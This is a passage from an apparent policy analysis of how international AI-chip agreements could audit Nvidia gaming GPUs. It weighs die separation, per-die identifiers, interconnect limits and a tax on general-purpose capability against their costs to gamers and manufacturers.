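The auditors would keep counting about 45,000 of these cards, give or take 7,000, and remove the other 255,000, which would lower the total by about 108,000 H100-equivalents. Counting every untraceable card as an AI chip would give Nvidia and its distributors a good reason to keep records. Declarations like the one Micro Center asks RTX 5090 buyers to sign could serve as evidence.

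The method would show who bought the cards, but not how the buyers used them. A gamer who ran a language model all day would still count as a gamer, and someone could collect cards from second-hand sellers after the audit. Auditors from one country would also need access to shops and customer records in another, and governments may refuse it.

The consequences of overcounting depend on the agreement. If the count only triggered a request for information, a wrong presumption would mean some extra paperwork for Nvidia. Under a production quota, the same mistake could raise the price of gaming cards or prevent Nvidia from making them. Small designers would suffer more than Nvidia, because they would have to pay for audits out of much lower sales.

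### Making gaming dies distinguishable

Auditors would have less to trace if Nvidia made gaming GPUs from a different die than its AI accelerators. The foundry could then count gaming and AI dies separately from the start, because each would have its own masks.

But a separate die would help only if it were also worse at AI, because otherwise AI companies would buy the gaming version. Nvidia could give it slower tensor cores, as it did for the RTX 5090 D by limiting an existing die. It could also design memory controllers that each support only one memory chip, so that workshops couldn't double a card's memory by adding chips to the back of the board. Larger memory chips might still get around that limit, and games need some tensor performance for features like DLSS.

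The masks for the second chip would be a small part of the cost. Even at $40 million, the price SemiAnalysis expected for a 3-nanometer set, they would add about $67 to each of 595,000 dies. Nvidia would also have to pay engineers to design and check the chip, and could no longer use flawed AI dies in gaming cards.

The loss of flexibility could cost far more. An RTX PRO 5500 sells for about $9,400 more than the RTX 5090's launch price. If Nvidia misjudged demand and could sell 59,500 dies, a tenth of the number in the example, only as gaming cards, it would give up about $560 million in sales. Even after subtracting the cost of the workstation card's extra memory, the loss would probably be much larger than the cost of the masks.

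A permanent identifier on each die would be cheaper. When Nvidia binned a GB202 die, it could record the die's number and burn the intended product into the die's fuses. An inspector could then compare the foundry's die count with Nvidia's binning records. Unlike a serial number on the card, the die's number would stay with the GPU if a workshop moved it to another board. Sastry and colleagues say it is still unclear how best to add such an identifier at low cost, but they mention using tiny physical differences between chips as fingerprints.

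Identifiers would still let Nvidia decide late which dies become gaming cards, but they would not stop buyers from using those cards for AI. Preventing that would require limits on the cards themselves.

Sastry and colleagues discuss letting chips exchange data at full speed only within a small approved group, with slow connections to chips outside it. Gamers would lose little, because games don't benefit from large numbers of GPUs. But gaming cards exchange data over the same PCIe connection that games use to load graphics, so a limit on total traffic could slow games. The restriction also wouldn't prevent inference on one card or one server. Shavit suggests regulating the high-capacity network switches that would connect large groups of such chips, which would leave the cards unchanged.

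Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on general-purpose capabilities or fast networking, to encourage manufacturers to sell consumer chips that run only a limited range of software, as game consoles do. The tax alone wouldn't stop AI companies, since another $100 would hardly matter to a company willing to pay $8,500 for an RTX 5090. The tax's effect would depend on how many gamers accepted a restricted card. Those who also use their GPU for 3D design, scientific software or their own AI projects would have to pay the tax, and Nvidia could lose some of the students and developers who learn to program its GPUs on a gaming card.
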